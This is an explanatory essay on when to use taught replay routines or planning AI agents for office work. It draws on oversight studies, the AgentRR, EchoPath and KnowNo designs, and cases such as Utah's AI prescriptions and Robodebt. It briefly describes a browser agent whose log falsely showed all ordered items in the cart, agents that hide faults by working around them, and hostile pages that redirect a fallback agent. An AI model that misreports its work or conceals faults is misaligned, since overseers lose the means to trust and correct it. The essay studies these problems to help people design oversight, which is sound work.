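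Many of these rules are extremely broad. About 5% of users had allowed any command, and another 43% had allowed almost as much, such as any Python program. An agent with that permission can write a program that deletes files or sends them to a stranger.

Even a narrow rule can cover cases that nobody considered, because a person usually approves it with one case in mind. Suppose the employee gets tired of confirming uploads in April and, thinking of taxi receipts, tells the agent that it may always send files from the Receipts folder to the expense site. In June, the employee saves a hospital bill in that folder for an insurance claim. The agent follows the rule and uploads the bill with the month's other receipts, and the employee's manager sees it.

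People have little reason to delete a rule that saves them trouble, so the list tends to grow. New rules can also combine with old ones, as routines in a library do. If the employee later lets the agent email anything on the expense site to the accounts team, the agent can send them the hospital bill too.

Software that checks whether a user has consented can make a similar mistake. When Anthropic's automated check let a dangerous action through, it had usually detected the danger but counted something the user had said or approved earlier as permission. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

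With the automated check on, Claude Code ignores the broadest rules and keeps the narrow ones. An office could go further by making every standing approval expire after a few months, or by tying it to one routine instead of the whole agent. Approving a taught routine is also a standing approval, but it covers particular steps, so the agent is less likely to do something unexpected. Changing data can still cause problems, since a routine that uploads everything in the folder would upload the hospital bill too.

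### Why reliable systems are hard to oversee

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explained why people make poor backups for automatic systems. It dealt mainly with industrial plants, where automation ran the process and an operator watched for trouble. Studies of vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

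Skills also fade when people don't use them. An operator usually has to take over because something has gone wrong, when the job demands more skill than usual. Operators who ran a plant by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what it was doing, but someone taking over in an emergency has no time for that. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the most operator training.

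The same thing can happen with expense reports, though they are less urgent than a chemical plant. After two years of smooth automatic filing, the employee may no longer know which category train tickets belong in or what a correct total looks like. When the routine stops and needs help, the employee has to relearn the job before fixing the problem. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. The employee could similarly file an occasional report by hand, though this would use up some of the time that automation saves.

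Recent experiments with AI agents show similar lapses of attention. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks didn't catch. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 defects (39%). In 79% of the cases where they missed one, they still rated their confidence at four or five out of five. Better programmers caught more defects, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

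A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects in tasks that came right after a visible failure. When the agent did one task correctly in between, they caught one of 11. That second figure comes from only six people, and participants overall did about equally well before and after seeing a failure, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

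Better displays may not be enough to solve the problem. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) first watched 12 people use an agent that operates a web browser. One participant ordered a pizza, garlic puffs and fries. The agent added only two of the items, but its log listed all three in the cart, and the participant believed it. The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a final study with 12 people, participants found errors faster with this display but were not meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident when they missed an error.

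Reviewing a reliable agent also takes a lot of time for each error found. If an agent makes a mistake in one report out of 200 and each review takes five minutes, a reviewer who catches every mistake spends nearly 17 hours per mistake found, and one who catches only 40% spends about 42 hours.

Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems "fail obviously", and warned that a system can hide a developing fault by compensating for it. A routine with good checks makes a fault obvious by stopping, while a planning agent often hides it by working around it. If the agent finds a way round a broken link to the card statement each month, the employee may hear about the broken link only when the workaround fails too.

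### A simple model of the cost

Suppose a routine takes R minutes to teach and review, then s minutes per run to spot-check. On each run, there is a probability d that it needs a repair, which takes M minutes. A planning agent needs no teaching but takes p minutes of review per run. After n runs, the attention that each has used is

routine: R + n(s + dM)

planning agent: np

The two are equal when

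n = R / (p − s − dM)

If R = 60, s = 0.5, M = 45, d = 0.02 and p = 5, each run of the routine takes half a minute of checking and an average of 0.9 minutes of repair. That is 3.6 minutes less human attention than the agent needs, so the routine makes up for the hour of teaching after 17 runs. This takes less than a month for a daily job but nearly a year and a half for a monthly expense report.

The saving disappears quickly if the routine breaks more often:

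| Chance that a run needs a repair | Minutes saved per run | Runs to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.6 | 17 |
| 5% | 2.25 | 27 |
| 8% | 0.9 | 67 |
| 10% | 0 | Never |

The saving also shrinks if the agent needs less review. With d back at 2%, cutting the review from five minutes to two raises the break-even point to 100 runs. If the review takes 1.4 minutes or less, the routine never breaks even.

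Agents with nearly the same accuracy can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's, probably because the latter gave better signs of which results to check. The same paper cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems, in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, so frequent human attention was still normal.

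The model includes the minutes people spend but not the damage from mistakes that nobody notices. A reviewer who spot-checks a routine for half a minute will miss many of its silent errors. A reviewer who spends five minutes on an agent's work may not catch many either, if they perform like the participants in the programming experiment.

### What maintenance costs

Few academic studies seem to measure how long it takes to repair robotic process automation (RPA) routines. *How to Keep RPA Maintainable?* (2020), which draws on four case studies, warns that maintenance can become a heavy burden as an organisation adds routines, and offers 11 guidelines for reducing it. Better measurements exist for automated software tests, which click through a program's screens much as an office routine does.

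Alégroth, Feldt and Kolström (2016), in *Maintenance of Automated Test Suites in Industry*, measured maintenance time at Saab, where test scripts for an air-traffic system had gone unused for so long that they no longer ran. The scripts had taken an average of 252 minutes each to write. Repairing them for a newer version of the system took 110 minutes on average, with a range from 10 to 320. Adapting the repaired scripts to a similar system for another airport took only 23 minutes, which the researchers used as an estimate of the time needed for regular upkeep. Two people made the repairs together, so the total working time may be twice as long.

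The researchers also tried to predict the repair times from changes in the written test instructions, but their estimates barely correlated with the actual times. This makes M hard to plan for. One tester at Siemens said maintenance could take up to 60% of the weekly time spent on automated tests.

If R is 252 minutes and M is 110, as at Saab, and the other values stay the same, a routine breaks even after 110 runs. With regular upkeep, M falls to 23 minutes and the routine breaks even after 63 runs, although regular upkeep also means more frequent repairs. Saab's scripts averaged 306 lines of code and tested a complicated system, so a recorded expense routine should take much less time to make and repair.

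*Visual GUI testing in practice* (2020) reports that 17% to 20% of the test scripts for one program needed repair after an update, compared with 48% to 59% in an earlier study of another program. These rates are per update, not per run, so d depends on how often people use the routine between updates.

If the expense site has four updates a year and each has a 50% chance of breaking the routine, the routine needs two repairs a year on average. For a job that runs every working day, d is then about 0.8%, and the original example breaks even after 15 runs. For a monthly report, d is about 17%, and the routine never breaks even. Even if only 20% of updates break it, the monthly routine needs 40 runs to break even, which takes more than three years. But if 20 colleagues share the routine and one person repairs it for everyone, it breaks even within the first month at either breakage rate.

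## Can a system combine taught routines with planning?

A monthly routine that breaks at every other site update may never save as much time as it took to teach. It becomes more useful if a planning agent can handle the breakages. Suppose that in April, the taxi receipt is missing from the folder and the expense site has split "Travel" into "Rail" and "Air". Developers have tried three ways of combining routines with planning, and each would handle these two problems differently.

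One design gives a planning agent fixed routines as tools. The agent compares the folder with the card statement, asks the employee for the missing receipt, and then calls the filing routine with the month and folder as parameters. Zhao and colleagues suggest using GPA this way, with the agent doing the reasoning and calling GPA to carry out the clicks. When the routine can't find "Travel", it returns an error, and the agent has to decide what to do next. If the agent can also control the browser, it may bypass the routine's limits by filing the report itself.

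Another design runs the routine first and calls a planning agent only when the routine fails. The routine uploads the receipts it finds and stops at the category menu. The agent reads the new labels, picks "Rail" for the train ticket, and lets the routine continue. But no step looks for missing receipts, so the report goes in without the taxi fare.

In the remaining design, a planning agent chooses every step, but each action must pass checks derived from demonstrations. The agent finds the taxi receipt in the employee's email and works out the new categories. A check then blocks the upload because every receipt in the demonstrations came from the Receipts folder. That may annoy the employee, but the same check would have blocked the private dinner bill.

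### AgentRR: a planner inside checks

The fullest account of planning within checks comes from Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Get Experience from Practice*. Their design, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, is called AgentRR (Agent Record & Replay), and it has three phases:

1. **Record.** The system saves each action and the state in which it happened. It stores the elements involved in the action in detail and the rest of the page roughly. A person can make the recording, and so can another AI model.
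2. **Summarise.** A model or a person compares recordings of similar tasks. Whatever the recordings have in common goes into a stored "experience", and the agent settles the rest at run time. This phase also produces the checks.
3. **Replay.** An agent carries out the experience on a new task, and the checks block any action that breaks a rule.

AgentRR stores experiences at two levels. A detailed experience records particular clicks or commands, with blanks for the values, so it runs quickly but needs nearly the same screen as before. An abstract experience describes the plan, such as "enter each receipt, then submit". It can still work after a redesign, but a capable model has to turn it into clicks. The system is designed to use the most detailed level that works reliably and to fall back on the abstract one when the detailed one no longer fits the screen.

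Feng and colleagues describe four kinds of check:

| Kind of check | What it tests | April's expense report |
|---|---|---|
| Execution flow | The run hasn't entered a state outside the approved procedure | The agent can't submit before the employee confirms |
| Preconditions | Everything an action depends on is in place | Each receipt has a category before the agent enters its amount |
| Data | The values match the task and its limits | Every date falls in April |
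| Safety invariants | Conditions hold however the agent fills in the variable parts | The agent uploads each receipt once, however many there are |

The checks form what security engineers call a trusted computing base, the part of a system that has to be right for the rest to be safe. It should be small enough for a person to examine without understanding the whole agent. A check can be a few lines of code, such as a ban on clicking certain buttons, or a plain-language rule that a second, smaller model applies. The second kind is much harder to trust, because a person can't read even a small model's logic the way they can read code.

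A model can write the checks too, and the user is then supposed to verify them. Feng and colleagues say that once the user has audited the checks and trusts them, the agent is guaranteed to meet the user's safety requirements. They also mention bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find faults. But the guarantee covers only what the checks test, and people predict the behaviour of simple if-then rules less accurately when the rules contain bugs. An employee might approve a sensible-looking check on dates without noticing that no check covers the payee.

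The paper presents a design with one worked example and no measured success rate. In the example, a user recorded two ways of filling in an online form, and AgentRR then filled it in from a request in ordinary language. OpenAI's agent of the time spent about three minutes on the form and didn't finish. One of AgentRR's checks rejected an attempt to fill in the gate field before the date field, because neither recording had used that order. Such a check would prevent a real error on some forms but block a valid approach on others. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this tension and say their prototype generalises cautiously.

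### What the follow-up work measured

The same group later built versions of AgentRR for phones. In *MobiAgent* (2025), a small model compares the new task's description with earlier ones and predicts how many opening steps they share. The phone repeats those steps without calling the main model. The system could replay 30% to 60% of actions when simulated users spread their requests evenly over an app's functions, and 60% to 85% when 80% of requests concerned 20% of the tasks, which is closer to real habits.

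More than 99% of the replayed actions were correct, though even rare mistakes add up over a long task. *MobiAgent* argues that such mistakes don't spoil the final result, because the next screen looks wrong and the main model usually goes back. Going back can undo opening the wrong menu, but it can't undo a payment.

*Beyond Training* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the next version, MobiMem, and reports that its replay feature already runs on a flagship smartphone. On 454 everyday tasks, such as booking trains and ordering food, it reused 77.3% of actions with templates written by people and 59.7% with templates written by a model. Tasks run only on the phone's own processor took 153 seconds on average without replay, and most took between 10 and 50 seconds with it.

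MobiMem checks that the recorded button or field is still on the screen before acting. This check is useful for detecting drift, but it covers little of the table above. Neither paper measures how often checks stop a harmful action or block a harmless one, so the safety part of AgentRR remains untested.

### EchoPath: replay first, plan last

*EchoPath*, a September 2026 paper from Johns Hopkins University and Amazon, reports the best measurements of a routine that can hand over to a planner. An agent works out the task once, without a human demonstration, and a separate program checks the result. If the result is right, a model removes the detours from the recording and marks which typed values may change next time. Removing detours shortened the recordings by about 30%.

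On a later run, EchoPath looks for a saved picture of each target at sizes from half to double the original. It clicks only if the best match has a similarity of at least 0.78 and beats the next-best match by at least 0.02. The second condition guards against screens with several identical buttons. If the match fails, help comes in two stages:

- A model looks for that one target. If a dialog is in the way, the model may click a button that dismisses it. The replay then continues.
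- If the whole procedure no longer fits, for instance because the wrong program is open, a planning agent takes over. It may receive the old steps as a guide.

The first stage gives the model much less freedom than the second, although dismissing a dialog still takes judgement. For example, if a dialog reads "Delete duplicate reports?", the model would have to pick Cancel.

The developers tested EchoPath on 159 OSWorld tasks that an agent had already completed once. They lowered the screen resolution for the second attempt so that the old click positions would be wrong. Their comparison system, Synapse, gives a planning agent the earlier run to read and lets it make a new plan.

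| System and model | Success | Median tokens | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoPath, GPT-5.5 | 91.2% | 20,370 | 127.5 s |
| EchoPath, Claude Sonnet 5 | 92.8% | 30,503 | 139.3 s |
| EchoPath, Kimi K3 | 87.3% | 19,928 | 130.5 s |
| Synapse, GPT-5.5 | 91.8% | 586,386 | 315.7 s |

With the same model, EchoPath used about 97% fewer tokens and 60% less time than Synapse and completed one task fewer. Reliability was practically equal, so replay's advantage here was efficiency. EchoPath with GPT-5.5 failed 14 tasks for which it had a validated recording, when only the resolution had changed. The results don't show how many of the successes needed a model's help, but token use ranged from under 700 to about 246,000, so some runs probably needed a lot.

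In the test, EchoPath could also use OSWorld's scoring script to save only the runs that passed, but most offices have no such script. For expense reports, somebody would have to write one or inspect the first report carefully. *EchoPath* recommends the system for stable workplaces with controlled software versions, and does not claim it can handle broad redesigns.

### How a system can tell that it has left familiar ground

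A fallback is useful only if the system detects that it needs one. The simplest way to detect this is a confidence threshold, like the one GPA applies before each click. However, users can't infer from the score how often the system will be wrong, because a score of 0.78 doesn't mean a 78% chance of being right.

Before EchoPath starts a run, it checks whether the screen fits the recording. The developers tested this check on 50 screens that didn't fit, most of them from a different program, and it accepted 11. It did better on suitable screens, accepting 49 of 50. Later checks on individual clicks might catch some of the 11, but a system that accepts 22% of unsuitable screens will often fail to call for help when it should.

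Conformal prediction is a statistical method for setting the threshold to achieve a stated error rate. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) applied it to robots that take instructions in ordinary language. If their system, KnowNo, is told to "place the bowl in the microwave" and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one, it should ask which bowl the person means.

KnowNo has a language model propose four possible next steps, adds "an option not listed here", and asks the model how likely each option is to be right. Before use, people label the correct option in N example situations. Let f(x, y) be the model's confidence in option y in situation x. Each example gets a score κ, equal to 1 minus the model's confidence in the correct option, so a high score means the model did badly. For an accepted error rate ε,

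q = the ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉-th smallest of the N scores

C(x) = { y : f(x, y) ≥ 1 − q }

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. C(x) is the set of options that remain. If it holds one option, the robot acts. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

With 99 labelled examples and an error rate of 10%, q is the 90th smallest score. If q is 0.7, every option with a confidence of at least 0.3 stays in. For a train ticket, the model might give "Rail" 0.6 and "Other travel" 0.35. Both stay in, so the system asks. If the model gives "Rail" 0.9, only "Rail" stays in, so the system acts.

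The set is guaranteed to contain the correct option at least 90% of the time. This is because the score for a new situation of the same kind is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100 scores, so it has at least a 90% chance of being in the lowest 90. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor. When Ren and colleagues swapped in GPT-3.5, which was biased towards certain answer letters, the system still met its target, but it asked for help in 86% of cases instead of 67%.

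For tasks with several steps, KnowNo scores each example by its lowest-confidence step, which extends the guarantee to the whole task. In 50 trials, a robot arm sorting toy food succeeded 74% of the time against a target of 75%, compared with 38% when it never asked for help. But it asked at least once in 92% of the trials. A robot using a newer model would presumably ask less often for the same guarantee.

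Higher targets also need more examples. For an error rate of 0.1%, the formula requires at least 999 examples. With fewer, the system keeps every option and always asks. Ren and colleagues took about four hours to label 400 multi-step examples, so labelling 999 would take about ten.

The guarantee of success holds only if the new situations come from the same source as the examples, the person answers correctly, the text given to the model describes the surroundings accurately, and the robot can carry out the chosen action. Drift violates the first condition. After a redesign, the labelled examples describe the old expense site, so the 90% guarantee no longer holds. KnowNo is therefore better at handling unclear requests in familiar settings than at noticing that the setting has changed.

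Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, offer a guarantee that doesn't need a stable setting. Their imitator learns to act like a teacher by keeping many models of how the teacher might behave and weighting each by how well it has predicted the teacher so far. At every step, it consults the set Π of models with the most weight. For each action a, it uses the lowest probability that any of them gives:

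P(imitator takes a) = min over π in Π of π(a)

P(imitator asks) = 1 − the sum of these minimums

Suppose two models remain. One assigns probability 0.9 to the teacher filing a ticket under "Rail" and 0.1 to "Other", and the other assigns 0.2 and 0.8. The imitator uses the lower probability for each label, so it picks "Rail" 20% of the time, picks "Other" 10% of the time, and asks the teacher the remaining 70%. If both models assigned 0.9 and 0.1, it would never ask.

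Cohen and colleagues prove that if an event would have been unlikely with the teacher always in charge, its probability with the imitator in charge also has an upper limit. They also prove that the questions become rarer over time. Unlike DAgger, the method doesn't need practice runs that start afresh, so it suits work where mistakes can't be undone.

In a toy example, an imitator at a travel agency learned what kinds of restaurant three fussy clients liked. It had about half a million possible models of its teacher. Across 20 simulations, it asked an average of about 487 questions in 32,768 time steps, and no client left. However, in more than half of those steps, no client wanted a recommendation.

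The proof assumes almost nothing about the environment, but it assumes that the teacher's true behaviour, including how the teacher would react to a redesigned site, is among the imitator's candidate models. The designers have to guess how much initial weight that true model has, and the teacher must be available whenever the imitator queries them. The imitator also copies the teacher's mistakes. An office could approximate the method by running several AI models and stopping when their answers differ, but the proof would not cover this, because models with similar training may give the same wrong answer.

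### What a fallback does to the error rate

Suppose 95% of runs stay within the routine, which makes a silent error in 0.1% of them. The other 5% are unusual in some way and go to a planning agent, which makes a silent error in 4% of them. The total is

0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 4% = 0.095% + 0.2% = 0.295%

In 10,000 runs, that is about 30 silent errors. About 20 of them come from the 5% of runs that the agent handled, so a company that tests only the routine leaves the source of about two thirds of its errors untested. Halving the routine's error rate would reduce the total only to about 0.25%, while halving the agent's would reduce it to about 0.2%.

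This calculation assumes that the system recognises every unusual run. If it misses 22% of them, as EchoPath's starting test did with unsuitable screens, the routine continues in 1.1% of all runs when it should have stopped. If all of these ended in silent errors, the total silent error rate would be about 1.35%, more than four times the calculated rate. Later checks should keep the actual rate well below that, but better detection could still prevent more errors than a better planner.

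### Stopping, asking or planning

With the same numbers, 500 of 10,000 runs need a fallback:

| Fallback | What it costs | Silent errors from the 500 runs | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Someone finishes 500 jobs by hand | None by the system | The job is late or half done |
| Ask | Someone answers 500 questions, and each run waits | As many as the wrong answers that people give | People approve without thinking |
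| Plan | Model time and tokens | 20 | Nobody knows that anything unusual happened |

Stopping is the safest option for the expense report, provided the routine stops at a good point. If it stops after uploading six of nine receipts and the employee restarts it from the beginning, the report may contain six duplicates. To avoid this, a routine needs either a way to undo its work or a record of how far it got.

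Asking produces fewer silent errors than planning as long as people get fewer than 4% of the answers wrong. The paid testers approved most dangerous commands, which casts doubt on whether people can be that accurate, but those testers faced long runs of harmless requests. Here, each question concerns a real difficulty, and the system can make it specific. "Is this ticket Rail or Other travel?" is harder to answer without thinking than "Continue?". KnowNo's set of remaining options supplies such questions automatically.

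Planning requires the least human attention, but it gives the model the most freedom in the runs where the recording is least helpful. Steps fixed in advance give some protection against prompt injection, but an attacker could design a page to make the routine fail, and the agent that takes over would read the page without that protection. The agent should therefore have no more permissions during a fallback than the routine had, unless a person grants them.

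A system can use different fallbacks at different steps. It could let a model look for a button that has moved, but ask the user about an unfamiliar category and stop if anything unexpected appears after Submit. Syll, the agent that follows demonstrated screens, does something similar for actions with outside effects. According to Zhang and colleagues, it prepares a purchase or message as a proposal and waits for the user's approval.

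The system also has to decide whether to save the planner's changes. When a recorded action no longer works, MobiMem lets the model find a new one and saves it for next time. The user doesn't have to fix the routine, but if the model files April's train ticket under "Air", the mistake can become part of the routine and recur every month. EchoPath saves a new route only after a separate check has confirmed the result. An office without such a check could have the employee approve the changed step, as with any other taught routine.

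## Which tasks suit which kind of agent?

Even in a combined system, someone has to decide which steps to fix in advance and which to leave to a model. Six features of a task matter most:

| Feature | Why it matters | April's expense report |
|---|---|---|
| How often the task recurs | Each run has to repay part of the cost of teaching | Monthly, so a routine pays off slowly unless colleagues share it |
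| How much instances vary | A difference the teacher didn't foresee can cause a stop or a wrong action | The receipts differ, but the form is the same |
| How fast the software changes | Drift breaks routines | A few site updates a year |
| Whether errors can be undone | An irreversible error costs more | Easy before payment, awkward afterwards |
| How quickly someone notices errors | The damage can grow in the meantime | A wrong category may go unnoticed until an audit |
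| Whether strangers can supply input | Hostile text can redirect a planning agent and give either kind false data | Receipts come from outside the company |

Routines suit frequent, uniform tasks in stable software. When errors are permanent or slow to be noticed, the better choice is whichever system makes fewer silent errors. That will often be a routine with good checks, but a macro without checks could easily do worse than a careful agent.

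Salesforce expects planning agents to handle "novel and exploratory tasks" and replay to handle "high-volume, high-stakes repetitive work". It also warns that maintaining conventional automation scripts can take more developer hours than the manual work they replace. The advice about volume and repetition is sound, but high stakes are a reason to choose replay only if it makes fewer silent errors than a planning agent.

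### When is it worth accepting more stops?

Suppose a routine stops in 4% of runs and makes a silent error in 0.1%. A planning agent stops in only 1% but makes a silent error in 0.5%. Each stop costs $8 of someone's time, and each silent error costs L dollars. These numbers are illustrative. The expected loss per run is

routine: 0.04 × 8 + 0.001L = 0.32 + 0.001L

planning agent: 0.01 × 8 + 0.005L = 0.08 + 0.005L

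The routine and the agent cost the same when 0.004L = 0.24, which gives L = $60. The routine is cheaper if a silent error costs more than that, and the agent is cheaper if it costs less.

If drift raises the routine's stops to 30%, its loss becomes 2.40 + 0.001L and the threshold rises to $580.

| Cost of a silent error | Routine | Routine under drift | Planning agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $0.34 | $2.42 | $0.18 |
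| $60 | $0.38 | $2.46 | $0.38 |
| $580 | $0.90 | $2.98 | $2.98 |
| $5,000 | $5.32 | $7.40 | $25.08 |

At $5,000 per silent error, even a routine that stops in nearly a third of its runs costs less than a third as much as the agent. But this assumes that drift only causes stops. If drift also raises the routine's silent error rate to 0.3%, the threshold doubles to $1,160, and at 0.5% the routine is never cheaper than the agent.

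Because teaching a routine has a cost, it matters how often the task recurs. If teaching takes $40 of someone's time and a silent error costs $100, the original routine saves 16 cents per run and pays for itself after 250 runs. If a silent error costs $1,000, it pays for itself after only 11. Repairs and routine reviews, which the earlier model of human attention covers, would increase both numbers of runs.

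Silent error rates are much harder to measure than stops, which appear in a log. Checking 1,000 runs of each system would turn up about one error by the routine and five by the agent, which is weak evidence for a decision, and would take about 167 hours at five minutes per check. If the reviewers caught only 40% of the errors, the threshold would seem to be $150 instead of $60, and a company whose errors cost $100 each would wrongly choose the agent.

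An average rate can also mislead, because a routine with a wrong rule may fail every time while hundreds of others work. The cost of a silent error is just as hard to estimate. Most cost little, but a rare disaster like Knight Capital's can cost more than all the others combined, and a company's own records may not contain one yet. It's often more practical to calculate the threshold first and then ask whether a silent error could plausibly cost more.

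### Medicine: Utah's acne prescriptions

Bruce (2026) reported on 5 October, in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, that Utah had approved an AI from Nolla Health to write first-time acne prescriptions under physician oversight. Adults fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces from five angles, and the app produces a treatment plan in 10 to 15 minutes.

In Utah's acne pilot, the AI can choose only from preapproved topical treatments, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). Patients with severe or complex acne go to a human doctor, according to Sunil's *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (2026). This makes the system more like a routine with approved branches than a planning agent, although a model picks the branch. The short list limits the harm a wrong choice can do, but wrong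 choices are still possible.

Physician review loosens in stages, as Leib (2026), in *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’*, explains:

| Stage | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two physicians independently approve each prescription before the patient receives it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | The AI issues prescriptions, and a physician reviews every case afterwards |
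| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with an escalation or a side effect |

ASCO AI in Oncology describes daily reviews in the second stage and weekly ones in the third, while Leib gives "at least weekly" for the second. To move up a stage, the company needs 95% agreement between the system and physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. The company says clinicians have already agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases.

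These targets are better at exposing common mistakes than rare ones. Even if none of 500 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate could be as high as about 0.6%. Sampling can also miss rare mistakes. If the AI wrote 100 prescriptions a month and 1% were wrong, a 10% sample would have only about a 10% chance of including a wrong one. Side effects go to a physician anyway, but a patient whose cream doesn't work may never report it.

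The state's contract, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), covers only the services in the approved proposal, and all parties must give signed, written approval for any amendment to the proposal. The company can't use its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm, so it has a financial reason to look for silent errors.

Utah had already tried AI for renewing prescriptions, a more uniform task because a human has chosen the drug. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reported that Doctronic's system could renew 190 common drugs, excluding painkillers, injectables and ADHD drugs. In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board called for its suspension. The state refused because, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*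 (2026), a physician was still reviewing every renewal.

The Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no reports of serious safety incidents after about three months, but also no robust evidence of benefits. Outside testers had found possible vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse. The system takes input from strangers, some of whom may lie to get a drug, so its hard stops for controlled substances make sense. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, the AI in a separate pilot for psychiatric drugs hands the patient to a clinician if it detects signs such as suicidality or mania.

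Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the acne pilot raises the question of whether the app is a medical device that needs review by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In July, the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the FDA had signalled it did not plan to intervene in the renewal programme.

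### Approving changes in advance

The FDA allows manufacturers to make some changes to AI medical devices under a predetermined change control plan. Vecchione explains in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* that the plan describes the modifications a manufacturer expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and what effects they may have. The FDA reviews the plan as part of a marketing application. According to Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, the manufacturer can then make the covered changes without a new application each time, but some other changes still require one.

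A hypothetical acne device might have a plan that lets its maker retrain the model on new photographs, provided the new version matches dermatologists' choices at least as well as the old one. Adding oral drugs would be a much bigger change and might well need a new application. The same idea could work for an office routine that repairs itself, if the employee approves certain kinds of repair in advance.

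The plan works only if its tests are good enough, because a retrained model could pass on average and still do worse for patients with a rare skin condition.

### Factories: taught arms and general-purpose models

Many industrial robots run routines that a technician taught them by guiding the arm through the motions. This works well for welding car bodies because the movements are the same all day, the parts arrive in the same place, and the people running the factory decide when anything changes.

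ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, requires a risk assessment of the whole application, including the tool, the parts and the people nearby. It also requires safeguards such as emergency stops and limits on speed or force, so it does not rely on the taught program being right. The 2025 revision made the requirements for these safety functions more explicit, incorporated earlier guidance on people and robots sharing a workspace, and added cybersecurity. It also treats collaboration as a property of the application instead of the robot. That is sensible, since an arm that moves gently enough to work beside people becomes dangerous when it holds a blade.

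General-purpose robot models turn camera images and an instruction into movements. In April 2025, the company Physical Intelligence reported that its π0.5 model could clean kitchens and bedrooms in homes that weren't in its training data, though it still made mistakes. Cleaning suits this kind of model because nobody could teach a robot a separate routine for every arrangement of dirty plates, and most mistakes are easy to see and do little harm.

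A hardware limit on speed works equally well on a taught arm and one that a model controls. The risk assessment is harder with a general-purpose model because nobody can list every object the robot might pick up. A factory can make the assessment manageable by keeping the robot in a fenced cell with known parts, though this makes the robot less flexible. Either kind of robot can be safe to stand near but leave out a bolt, so the factory still needs to inspect the product.

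### Administration and payments

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how a fixed procedure can fail at a task that seems to suit it. From 2015 to 2019, the government used annual tax records to look for people who had been overpaid welfare. The scheme often spread a person's yearly income evenly across the year's fortnights, so someone who had worked for half the year and claimed benefits for the other half appeared to have been earning while on benefits.

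In 2021, the Federal Court of Australia found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each. The task was frequent and the calculation was simple, but the rule ignored how people's earnings varied. Officials designed the rule, so the case is not evidence of how often software learns a wrong rule from a demonstration. But it shows that a repeatable calculation needs checking against unusual cases before anyone runs it at scale.

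Customer service at the payments company Klarna is nearer the other end of the scale. In February 2024, Klarna announced that an AI assistant had handled two thirds of its customer service chats in the assistant's first month, including questions about refunds and disputes. A language model suits this work better than a recorded routine because customers describe their problems in many different ways. Customers also notice many of the assistant's mistakes themselves.

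Klarna reported a 25% fall in repeat inquiries. This is encouraging, but it doesn't measure silent errors, because a customer who receives too large a refund has little reason to write back. In 2025, Klarna's chief executive said its focus on cutting costs had lowered quality, and the company began recruiting people for customer service again.

Another advantage of replay for payments, Salesforce points out, is that a company can trace how an automated process reached an action if a regulator asks. With a taught routine, however, the trace may end at a recorded click and omit the clerk's reason for it.

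### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes special duties on high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants or assesses people's creditworthiness. An amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products EU safety law already covers. Filing an employee's expenses would not normally count as high-risk.

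Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act does not generally require a person to approve every action, which seems wise given how many dangerous commands the paid testers approved.

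Article 14 has no separate rules for fixed and adaptive systems. It requires oversight in proportion to a system's risks, autonomy and context of use. But the difference can matter elsewhere in the Act. A literal macro probably isn't an AI system, because the Act's definition is not meant to cover software that only executes rules written by people. Software that infers a procedure from a demonstration is more likely to qualify. A system for a listed use can also fall outside the high-risk category if it performs only a narrow procedural task, poses no significant risk and doesn't profile people. Copying applicants' details into a form might qualify, but ranking the applicants would not.

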